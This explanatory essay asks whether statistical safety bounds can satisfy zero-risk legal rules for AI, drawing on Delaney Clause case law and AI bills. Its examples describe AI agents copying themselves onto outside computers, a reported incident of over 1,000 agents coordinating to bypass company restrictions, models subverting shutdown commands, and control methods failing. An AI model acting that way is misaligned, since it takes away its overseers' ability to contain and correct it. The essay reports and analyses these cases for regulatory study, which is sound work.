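# Can a probabilistic safety bound satisfy a zero-risk rule for AI?

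## Zero-risk rules and probabilistic bounds

A zero-risk rule is a legal rule that forbids a hazard, or a hazardous property, outright and sets no tolerable level of it. A probabilistic safety bound is a statistical statement that a system's chance of causing some harm is below a small number. Some laws and proposals contain zero-risk rules, but the strongest evidence that developers can usually offer about an AI system is a bound, and it is not obvious that a bound can satisfy such a rule.

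Suppose a statute says that no AI agent on the market may be able to copy itself onto outside computers. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs, rather than only answering questions.) A developer runs its agent through three million test tasks, observes no copying, and sends the record to the regulator as proof of compliance.

If the three million clean tests were independent of one another and resembled real use, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the agent's chance of copying itself on any one task is below about one in a million. This figure comes from a rule of thumb that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which puts the upper limit on a complication's probability at roughly 3/n after n cases without one. But at ten million tasks a day, an agent that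 copied itself at a rate of one in a million would do so about ten times daily. Even an agent with a true rate of one in ten million would break the law about once a day, and it would have about a three in four chance of passing all three million tests.

### The Delaney Clause

American regulators faced the same conflict decades ago over cancer-causing substances in food. Between 1958 and 1962, Congress added provisions to food law, commonly called the Delaney Clause, that cover food additives, colour additives and drugs for food animals. Under the food-additive provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, no additive may "be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals, either when eaten or in other appropriate tests. That wording does not refer to the dose or the likelihood of cancer.

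The ordinary safety standard in the same statute did not require zero risk. According to *Federal Regulation of Carcinogenic Substances*, a 1977 survey by the US Office of Technology Assessment, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined "safe" as a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that a substance does no harm, and conceded that nobody could establish absolute harmlessness. A statistical bound is compatible with that standard, but Congress removed the standard for carcinogens. The survey described Delaney-type provisions as allowing "no regulatory discretion" and found no other federal law on carcinogens that constrained an agency in the same way.

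The Delaney Clause is the standard precedent because it set an explicit legal limit of zero on risks that scientists could later quantify. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to read an exception for trivial risks into the version covering colour additives. About sixty years after the original clause was enacted, the FDA banned six synthetic flavours even though its own quantitative risk assessments showed no danger to public health, as Armstrong and Dunaif recount in *Food Additive Reform*.

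The Delaney Clause is an imperfect precedent for the hypothetical AI statute because its ban applies only to additives found to cause cancer. An additive that showed no such effect in appropriate tests would face only the ordinary safety standard, whereas the AI statute forbids an AI to be able to copy itself, whether or not anyone has found that ability.

### The parts of a bound

A failure is one occurrence of the behaviour that the rule forbids. Someone has to choose the unit for counting failures, such as a query, task, hour or year. The failure probability, p, is the chance of a failure in one unit, and nobody knows its true value. The threshold, p₀, is the value that p must stay below. The confidence level is 1−α, where α is the rate at which the testing procedure gives a wrong bound over repeated use. The operating conditions are the inputs, users and surroundings for which the developer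 claims the bound, including how often each occurs.

Together these make up a PAC-style bound, short for "probably approximately correct": with confidence 1−α, the failure probability is at most p₀ under the tested conditions. In the example, p₀ is one in a million per task and α is 5%. The idea goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which was about machine learning rather than safety. A later commentary with the same title, *A theory of the learnable* (2018), restates the definition as a requirement that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a learning algorithm produce a program whose errors have a total probability of at most 1/h. "Approximately" covers the errors that remain in the program, and "probably" covers the chance of getting a worse program than promised. Safety testers set p₀ and α separately, whereas Valiant's definition used the single number h for both.

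Of these terms, people most often misread confidence. If many developers each ran three million tests on an agent whose true failure probability was above one in a million, at most about 5% of them would see no failures and so issue a false bound. The 95% describes the reliability of that procedure. It does not mean that a particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the threshold. Calculating that chance would also require an estimate of how likely the agent was to be safe before testing. Decision-makers often want a probability for the particular agent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, generally make yes-or-no claims, and proposes attaching to the top claim a probability that it is true. A regulator who receives a figure of "95%" should find out whether it describes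 the test procedure or the probability that the claim is true.

Operating conditions can change the result even when the model stays the same. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one language model's answers to one fixed prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how readily the model departs from its most likely next word. They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The absence of harmful answers at 0.7 supports a bound for that setting but not for 1.0.

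A safety bound depends just as much on less visible conditions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps, where testers start the agent at each step in turn and record whether it succeeds. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failed attempt in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the same test results support only 10 attempts. Both figures also assume that success rates measured from the prepared starting points are at least as high as those in deployment, which the tests do not check.

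### Two gaps from zero

A PAC-style bound falls short of zero risk in two ways. First, it permits any failure rate up to its threshold, so a system that fails once in every two million tasks satisfies a bound of one in a million. Second, the testing procedure has some chance, α, of certifying a system whose failure rate is above the threshold.

For a fixed number of tests, a higher confidence level means a higher upper bound on the failure probability. Three million tests without a failure give a bound of about 1.0 in a million at 95% confidence, 1.5 in a million at 99%, and 2.3 in a million at 99.9%. They give no useful bound at 100% confidence, because a system with any failure probability below 1 could pass every test by luck. More tests can lower the bound and raise the confidence, but no finite number can bring the bound to zero or the confidence in a useful bound to 100%.

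For a rule that forbids even one occurrence, the tolerated failure rate is a more serious obstacle than α. α mostly lets through systems that are slightly worse than certified, because the chance of passing falls quickly as the failure rate rises. If the tests are independent and the conditions hold, an agent with twice the tolerated rate would pass three million tests about once in 400 tries, and one with ten times the tolerated rate about once in ten trillion. The tolerated rate, however, applies to every unit of use for as long as the system runs, and the expected number of failures grows with the number of users. Quoting a higher confidence level does not remove this problem.

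### Impossible, probability zero, never observed

Much of the confusion about zero risk comes from failing to distinguish between events that are impossible, events that have probability zero, and events that nobody has yet observed.

Parker (2012), in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, gives a standard example in which the first two claims differ. A dart will land at one of infinitely many positions on a board, all equally likely. If each position had a positive probability, the probabilities of enough positions would add up to more than one, which is impossible. So each exact position has probability zero. The dart still lands on one of them, so an event of probability zero happens. Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, would reserve probability zero for the impossible and give each position an infinitesimal probability instead (a number above zero but smaller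 than every ordinary positive number). Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, answers their main arguments, and Parker shows that their view has the odd consequence that merely rotating certain patterns of points on the board would change their probability. Safety statistics uses the standard theory, in which the two claims differ.

For someone drafting a rule, "zero probability" and "not possible" are therefore different requirements wherever the hazard depends on a continuous quantity, such as position or time. For a language model, the difference mostly disappears. The model builds its output from a finite vocabulary of word fragments, and the last step of its calculation gives every fragment a probability above zero. There are finitely many outputs up to a fixed length, and each can occur unless the operator cuts off the unlikely fragments or places a filter between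 the model and the user. Nazeri and colleagues treat the probability of a harmful answer as "rarely exactly zero", even in a well-trained model. Read literally, a rule that a model must not be able to produce a certain text would be violated by any model without such a cutoff or filter, and no test would be needed to show it.

In practice, the wider gap is between "never observed" and the other two claims. Nazeri and colleagues demonstrate this with a method that searches for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. It calculates the exact probability of each one it finds and adds these up. The total is a lower bound on the true failure probability, and it holds with certainty rather than at some confidence level. The method can therefore show that a failure probability is above zero even when ordinary sampling has found no failures.

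More clean tests do little to help a developer show that a model meets a zero-risk rule, which requires that no method of prompting can produce a forbidden output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares this hypothesis with the alternative that some method can. When failures are rare, a clean record is almost as probable if such a method exists as if none does, so it barely changes the odds between the two hypotheses. One reproduced failure, however, almost settles the question.

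Whether a harm has "never been observed" also depends on who was looking and how. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns them not to infer from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how thorough the detection methods were. An AI developer usually relies on another program to label each output as harmful or harmless. Strictly, then, the record of three million clean tests shows only that the labelling program didn't label any of the outputs as harmful.

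Only an argument that covers every permitted case can support a claim of impossibility. Formal verification provides such an argument by proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a precise specification for every permitted input. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference of AI scientists, said that formal verification offers a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but judged that the methods of the time could not provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

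### The order of the work

Anyone who writes a zero-risk rule, shows compliance with it, or judges that compliance should start with its text, because statistics can't correct a misreading of what must be zero. The rule may prohibit the act, the ability to perform it, or a positive result in a specified test. The next question is whether the law lets the regulator apply a de minimis exception, which reads the rule as excluding risks too small to matter. If not, lawmakers can still replace the zero with either a detection limit, below which a result counts as zero, or a stated negligible-risk level.

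Calculation is useful only after that. A developer can calculate a bound from test results or, for some narrow and precisely specified properties, look for a proof. The regulator then has to choose a threshold and a confidence level, which makes sense only once it is clear how many tests each would require. Finally, once the system is in use, someone has to keep checking that the users, inputs and surroundings are still the ones for which the developer claimed the bound.

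## Working out what a rule sets at zero

A rule can allow no harmful events, no systems with a certain property or capability, no detections in a named test, or no leniency for violators. The statute in the self-copying example bans a capability, since it covers any agent that is able to copy itself. Changing a few words would make it a different law that requires different evidence.

| What the rule sets at zero | How the self-copying rule would read | What proves a violation |
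|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | No agent may copy itself onto an outside computer. | One copy on an outside computer |
| A property or capability | No agent may be able to copy itself onto an outside computer. | One demonstration, in a laboratory or anywhere else |
| Detections by a named test | No agent may copy itself during the agency's approved test. | One copy recorded in that test |
| Leniency | The agency must withdraw every agent that breaks the copying rule. | Whatever the copying rule itself requires |

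A probability bound is the right kind of evidence under a ban on events because it limits how often they should happen, but it is still only a forecast. If the failure probability is p and the agent carries out N independent tasks, the chance of no failure at all is (1 − p)^N. An agent that copied itself once in ten billion tasks on average, and carried out ten million tasks a day, would have about a 31% chance of breaking a ban on self-copying within a year. A regulator could reasonably use such a figure to decide whether to let the agent onto the market. But once the agent has copied itself, the developer has broken the law even if the bound was correct.

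A ban on a capability is about whether an agent has the ability at all, and a failure rate doesn't settle that. A developer who shows that an agent copies itself less than once in a million tasks has not shown that it can't. The relevant probability is the chance, given all the evidence, that the agent has the ability. The two are easy to confuse because either could be "one in a million", but the failure rate measures how often the agent does something over many tasks, while the other probability measures how sure someone is that it can. Good evidence that an ability is absent tends to come from a system's design. For example, an agent with no connection to outside computers cannot copy itself onto them, however it behaves in tests.

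If the rule counts detections in a named test, a developer complies by getting a clean result and has nothing to calculate. Some food-law rules on drug residues work this way. The three million clean tasks would satisfy a rule that named those tasks, even if the agent copied itself on its first day in use. The agency has to do the statistics, because it decides how long and how sensitive the test must be.

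"Zero tolerance" often means only that violations are treated without leniency. An agency may have no choice about the penalty but wide discretion in deciding whether a violation has occurred. A strict penalty therefore does not determine whether a probabilistic bound can satisfy the underlying rule.

### Reading the operative words

A reader can work out which kind of zero a text contains by starting with its operative words, the ones that create the legal duty, rather than its title or its sponsors' description. The first thing to check is whether the text forbids events, as "cause" and "release" suggest, or a property, as "capable of" and "capacity" suggest. The second is whether the ban takes effect only after a trigger, such as a finding, a test result or an official's decision. The third is whether the ban is qualified by words such as "reasonably" or "unreasonably". A text with one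 of these words is probably not a zero-risk rule, and a bound may satisfy it.

It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Missing evidence favours the developer if an agency must make a finding before it can act, but counts against the developer if it needs approval before it can release anything.

The Delaney Clause bans any additive "found to induce cancer". It qualifies neither the property of inducing cancer nor the finding that triggers the ban, so a low risk estimate does not exempt an additive. Such an estimate usually extrapolates from tumours seen in animals to the doses that people eat, so a manufacturer who offers one has already conceded the finding. (The D.C. Circuit held regulators to the same logic for colour additives.) The manufacturer can instead dispute the finding by arguing that the test was not appropriate or that the tumours arose by chance. The argument from chance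 is also statistical, but it concerns whether the effect exists, not how large it is.

A rule that applies only once a forbidden property is found gives developers a reason not to look for it. An AI rule copied from the clause would therefore need a separate duty to test.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the current AI proposal closest to the Delaney Clause. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. The bill, as Del Schlangen quotes it in Reason, defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first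 is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

This is a property ban. "Capacity" and "could" both concern what is possible, so a developer who put the chance of its model leading to superintelligence below one in a million would not have shown that the model lacked the trait. The ban's reach depends on whether the list of six traits is complete. If it is, "could lead to" only explains why the traits are listed, and compliance means checking for those six. If the traits are examples, any trait with a conceivable path to superintelligence would qualify, and no test could show that a model had none of them. A drafter can settle this by writing "means" before a complete list or "includes" before a list of examples.

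Sanders and Casar have described superintelligence differently over time. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary they issued before introducing the bill, includes any AI that equals or outdoes people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. Their later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance "across most domains". A model that equalled people at law, medicine and programming, without surpassing them, might fit the earlier description but not the later one.

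The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" would also require a developer to test more than the model as shipped. The developer would need to know what other people could make the model do by retraining it or giving it new tools, and somebody would have to decide what "easily" means.

Another part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had safety rules and a review process in place. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The amount of computing used in training is also a property of the system, but a developer can establish it from its own records, without statistics.

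Schlangen's main criticism in Reason is that the precursor ban would cover AI systems already in use. Schlangen cites the bill's sponsors, who wrote that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but, as Schlangen points out, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

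The sponsors base their case for banning traits on timing. In September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained internet access and worked together to bypass the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The office also said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accused all three of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises.

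*Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, makes the more general argument that methods of containing and controlling AI may fail once systems surpass human intelligence, and that even limited experiments could have irreversible results. If that is right, a ban on harmful events would apply too late, and a rule that tolerates some rate of failure would allow some chance of a disaster that nobody could undo. A ban on a trait that appears before the harm lets a regulator act while people are still in control.

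Schlangen seems right about the text. Whether this is a defect depends on what the sponsors want, and since they also want to pause advanced development, they may not mind if the text covers current models. According to their summary, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" such as subverting shutdown commands, and destruction would be reserved for superintelligence. But a developer whose model already had a listed trait couldn't comply by running more tests. It would have to remove the ability or withdraw the model, and it may be hard to remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without making it a worse programmer.

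The bill is less absolute about punishment. A person who violated it could face "not more than 20 years" in prison, so a lighter sentence is possible, though Sanders and Casar also propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A bound could therefore matter, because recklessness in American criminal law generally means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. A developer that had carefully measured a very low failure rate would have some evidence that it was not reckless, even if its system turned out to have a forbidden trait.

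S. 5493 is still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. S. 5493 would be a poor source for the wording of that ban because the term appears in it only once, without a definition.

### Qualified and conditional bans

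California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, started close to a zero-risk rule and later moved away from it. Early drafts exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build weapons that could cause mass casualties.

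The phrase "exclude the possibility" implies a zero standard for a property of the model, but two features weakened it. "Reasonably" made the test whether the developer had good enough grounds, so an estimate of the probability that the capability existed could have counted towards meeting it. The phrase was also part of an exemption rather than a ban, so a developer who couldn't exclude the possibility could still train the model, subject to safeguards.

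Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance", which they said did not mean full certainty, and then with a duty to take "reasonable care". Compliance then depended more on the developer's conduct than on the model's properties. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets an activity at zero. As quoted in *Superintelligence ban*, it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports lifting it and scientists broadly agree that the work would be done "safely and controllably". The statement has no legal force, but a legislature could adopt the same structure, an absolute ban that lasts until its conditions are met. A developer could not then use a bound to win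 an exemption for its own system. A bound could help only indirectly, by persuading scientists that the work would be safe, and the statement does not specify how safe it must be or how many scientists must agree.

### Bills that let the government judge danger

The leading proposals of late 2026 do not set anything at zero. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would be the strictest before release, requiring approval for each advanced model.

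The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have described its emergency power as depending on how dangerous a model is. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs said the government could stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". An official applying that test has to weigh how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a bound on the harm's probability is directly relevant.

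A bound would still serve a different purpose under each bill. Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, the developer would need the evidence before release, and a weak bound could be a reason to refuse approval. Under an emergency power like the one Jacobs described, the government would first have to identify a danger, and the developer would use a bound to rebut that claim.

Another federal draft comes closer to naming a tolerable level of risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the defined terms. This clearly isn't a zero-risk standard, but read literally, the phrase describes an acceptable amount of mitigation rather than of risk. A developer might meet such a standard by taking certain precautions, without calculating the remaining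 risk.

### The laws in force

No AI safety law in force sets a limit of zero on an advanced model's capabilities or failure rate. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026) found two basic requirements for advanced models in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: developers must have safety protocols, and they must report certain information and incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Tam's November 2026 legal overview, *United States*, adds that Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, that Connecticut has concentrated on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, and that the federal proposals are not yet law.

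The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices comes closest to setting a zero. As Miller and colleagues summarise it, the Act fully bans using AI for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character) and partly bans using it for inferring emotions and for biometrics. No level of social scoring is permitted. But the ban mainly governs what people choose to do with a system, so a company can comply by not building or using AI for that purpose, and a failure probability has little bearing on compliance.

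SB 53's definition of a critical incident includes 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the RAISE Act's includes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures help determine which incidents a developer must report, but they do not permit harm below those levels.

Developers comply with SB 53 largely by producing documents. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

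A zero could still become legally binding through those frameworks, because developers have to follow what they write in them. A company that promised never to deploy a model with a certain ability might impose a property ban on itself, at least until it revised the framework. If it instead promised to keep the probability of failure below a stated threshold at a stated confidence level, a probabilistic bound would be the evidence it needed to show compliance.

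## Whether a regulator may treat a tiny risk as zero

An agency that enforces a zero-risk rule may want to ignore trivial cases. In American law, its authority to do so comes from the de minimis doctrine, named after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Courts have read a de minimis exception into several statutes but refused to read one into the Delaney Clause, mostly because of its wording.

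### The de minimis doctrine

The standard account of the doctrine comes from *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a 1979 D.C. Circuit decision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had exempted some categories of polluters from parts of a permit programme under the Clean Air Act. The court was wary of such exemptions, because an agency has no power to revise a statute, but it recognised two grounds for them. One was administrative necessity, as when an agency lacks the staff, money or time to do everything the statute requires. The other was triviality, because courts should hesitate to read a statute as requiring "pointless expenditures of effort".

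According to the court, an agency can probably exempt cases in which regulation would bring "a gain of trivial or no value", unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". But the agency has to prove that the gain is trivial, and it can't exempt a case in which regulation would do some good merely because it thinks the cost too high. A bound on a system's failure probability may help to show that the gain is trivial, but it has no bearing on whether Congress was too rigid to allow an exemption.

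In the same year, Judge Leventhal (1979) applied similar reasoning to the legal definition of a food additive in *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy*. The FDA had banned drinks bottles made from a plastic containing acrylonitrile because it concluded that traces of the chemical would pass into the drink. Tests on a newer bottle found none, using a method that could detect ten parts per billion, but the FDA projected that smaller amounts would still get through. At one point its commissioner reasoned that any migration was enough to make the chemical an additive. By that logic almost everything that touches food is an additive, since any two substances in contact will in theory exchange some molecules. Leventhal held that Congress must have meant more than insignificant amounts. The commissioner could disregard migration "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns", but had to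 give reasons.

Nobody in that case had suggested that acrylonitrile caused cancer, so the passage was only dictum on the Delaney Clause, a remark that does not bind later courts. It still encouraged the FDA, which used the same reasoning in 1982 to approve a dye containing a carcinogenic impurity. In 1986 the agency went further and approved two dyes that were themselves carcinogens.

### Public Citizen v. Young

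The two dyes were Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, and the FDA approved them for externally applied cosmetics. It accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals and rejected the industry's argument that the animal tests were unsuitable. But a panel of government scientists had estimated that the lifetime cancer risk to people was at most one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It admitted that a literal reading of the Delaney Clause would forbid approval, but claimed inherent authority to make an exception. It indicated that any lifetime risk below one in a million would qualify.

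The consumer group Public Citizen sued. The D.C. Circuit took the estimates as accurate and agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that a person would run a one-in-a-million lifetime risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a mould toxin, every 250 days. A person would run the same risk by spending about 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington, because Denver gets more cosmic radiation. The estimated risk from Red No. 19 was a ninth as large. The court said that if the statute allowed a de minimis exception at all, this looked like a case for one.

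A risk that is trivial for each person can still add up across a population. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes for life, the worst-case estimates would imply about 27 cancers from Red No. 19 and about a one in 80 chance of at least one from Orange No. 17. Department of Justice lawyers wrote in a Supreme Court brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from either dye. For Red No. 19, that is true only if few people used it or if the estimate was much too high. The lawyers argued that it was too high because the FDA had made a worst-case assumption at every stage.

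The court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", mainly because of the statute's text. Once the agency finds that a colour additive induces cancer in people or animals, the additive "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed". The FDA has discretion over which tests are appropriate and what they show, but not over the consequence of the finding. The neighbouring provision strengthened this reading, because it tells the FDA to weigh probable exposure and other factors when it judges safety in general, which showed that Congress knew how to grant discretion and had withheld it for carcinogens.

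The legislative history supported the same conclusion. In 1960 Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, told Congress that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, and that if scientists found a way, the government would come back to ask for authority to use it. The House committee also heard a proposal much like the FDA's later policy, under which scientists could permit a minute amount that was "probably without hazard". The committee rejected the proposal because it would weaken the clause. The government's lawyers replied that the FDA was claiming only that the risk was trivial, not that there was a safe dose. The court thought this made the FDA's position worse, because if Congress would not allow doses thought to carry no risk, it would hardly allow doses that carried a small one.

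Supporters of the exception also cited an exchange in which senators agreed that the FDA should follow a "rule of reason". The court found the phrase ambiguous, and the senators had spoken the day after the Senate's final vote.

The judges thought that Congress could sensibly have chosen an absolute rule. Legislators were alarmed about cancer, saw little value in dyes and expected that they could correct any mistake. One of the doctrine's usual purposes is to save an agency effort, but an exception would not have done so here, because the FDA had done extra work to show that the risks were trivial.

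The cosmetics industry warned that an equally strict reading of the food-additive clause could deprive Americans of vitamins, calcium and protein, because animal tests had linked all three to cancer. The court answered that the case concerned only colours, and that the definition of a food additive excludes substances that experts generally recognise as safe. If the law did threaten essential foods, the court expected Congress to step in.

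After the litigation began, the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art expressing a regulatory judgment, so a substance that posed only a trivial risk did not "induce" cancer in the statutory sense, even if it gave laboratory animals tumours. The court regarded this as the same claim "in a new guise". The clause covers every animal, including one that receives a very high dose. Researchers already used high doses in 1960, because a few animals over a short period have to stand in for millions of people over many years. The FDA could use the latest science to decide whether a dye caused cancer in animals, but it couldn't then use a risk estimate to disregard that finding.

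The court was reluctant partly because the clause could reduce safety. A manufacturer that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million might switch to a toxic but non-carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 10 million. The judges wrote that the time for Congress to change the law "may well have arrived", but they could not change it themselves. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988. The Department of Justice had advised it to wait, partly because the EPA was still working out its policy on pesticides.

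### Les v. Reilly

The EPA announced that policy in October 1988, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected it in *Les v. Reilly* (Schroeder, 1992). The agency had listed the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as carcinogens, but it kept the regulations that allowed their residues in processed foods such as raisins, tomato products and cottonseed oil because it considered the cancer risk de minimis.

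The D.C. Circuit had left open whether the food-additive clause was as rigid as the one for colours, and the EPA's arguments were better than the FDA's had been. The law already allowed carcinogenic residues on raw crops, and these could pass into processed food as long as processing did not concentrate them above the level permitted in the crop. A National Academy of Sciences study had suggested that concentration might have little to do with cancer risk. The clause could therefore ban a pesticide that became concentrated while a more dangerous one stayed in use.

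Schroeder still found the statutory language "clear and mandatory". The history also weakened the EPA's case, because Representative James Delaney had proposed the ban partly because the FDA had approved small residues of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide. Agencies had applied the clause literally for thirty years, and Congress had re-enacted it several times without objecting. The EPA said it was still re-evaluating whether phosmet caused cancer, but it had never revoked its 1988 finding, so Schroeder held that the clause applied and left any change to the scheme to Congress.

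The Supreme Court left the decision in place. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, EPA officials said the standard might force them to ban at least 32 pesticides. William Reilly, a former head of the agency, had complained that more harmful products could replace low-risk ones. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause.

### Statutes that leave room for small risks

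Courts have been more flexible where Congress wrote a general standard such as "safe". In the Benzene case (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, 1980), the law told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. The agency had lowered the limit for benzene, a carcinogen, without first showing that the old limit left workers at significant risk. The Supreme Court's lead opinion held that "safe" does not mean risk-free and that the agency had to find a significant risk before it could regulate. Under such a law, a regulator may lack the authority to regulate tiny risks.

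Earlier in 1987, the D.C. Circuit had taken a similar view of the Clean Air Act when it said the phrase "an ample margin of safety" left the EPA to decide what risks were acceptable. In *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, which had also decided *Les*, let the EPA exempt minor sources of fine particles around Phoenix from pollution controls because the Act did not explicitly prohibit the exemption.

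Even the Delaney Clause can allow a small risk, because it applies to an additive as a whole and not to each substance in it. The Sixth Circuit's *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984) concerned Green No. 5, a dye that the FDA had approved in 1982. The dye contained traces of p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals, but the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. The court agreed with the FDA that the clause therefore did not apply, noting that Congress had mentioned impurities in the general safety provision but not in the clause. The impurity had to meet only the general standard of reasonable certainty, and the FDA could rely on two risk estimates, 1 in 30 million and 1 in 300 million, to find that it did.

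The results are hard to reconcile on safety grounds. On the higher estimate, Green No. 5 carried more than 600 times the risk of Orange No. 17, yet the FDA could approve the first and not the second. The distinction also depends on how sensitive the tests are. As the D.C. Circuit noted in *Young*, if an impurity has no safe dose, any dye that contains it would seem to be carcinogenic too. A test of the whole dye may not be sensitive enough to detect it.

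The FDA still uses this distinction, and in November 2026 it came down on both sides of it for a single chemical. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Revokes Authorizations of Substances for Use in Color Additive Production* (2026), the agency revoked its approval of methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables, because the chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals. But it refused to apply the clause to methylene chloride as a solvent for extracting colours from plants such as paprika, because any residue there would be an impurity. (An industry group had separately asked the FDA to withdraw the solvent approvals, since manufacturers had abandoned those uses.)

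### Loper Bright and Red No. 3

An agency that wants to tolerate a tiny risk can argue that the statute is ambiguous and that its own reading is reasonable, or it can accept that the statute covers the risk and claim de minimis authority to make an exception. The Supreme Court weakened the first argument in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) by ending *Chevron* deference, under which courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They still respect discretion that Congress has delegated to an agency, and the Court cited "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that give an agency flexibility.

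*Loper Bright* does not affect *Young*, where the D.C. Circuit had already refused to defer to the FDA because Congress's intent was clear. It matters more for the reasoning in *Scott*, where the Sixth Circuit gave the FDA's interpretation "considerable deference". *Loper Bright* did not overturn earlier decisions of that kind, but an agency that wanted to read a new AI statute in a similar way would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. The de minimis doctrine itself should survive, because it never depended on deference and is a presumption that courts apply when they interpret a statute themselves.

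In January 2025 the FDA applied the Delaney Clause and revoked its approval of Red No. 3 for food and ingested drugs, although it considered the dye safe for people (*Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest*, Federal Register, 2025). Red No. 3, which gives sweets, cakes and some medicines a cherry-red colour, causes thyroid tumours in male rats at high doses. The FDA had refused to approve it for cosmetics in 1990 but left the food and drug approval in place (*Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of FD&C Red No. 3*, Federal Register, 1990).

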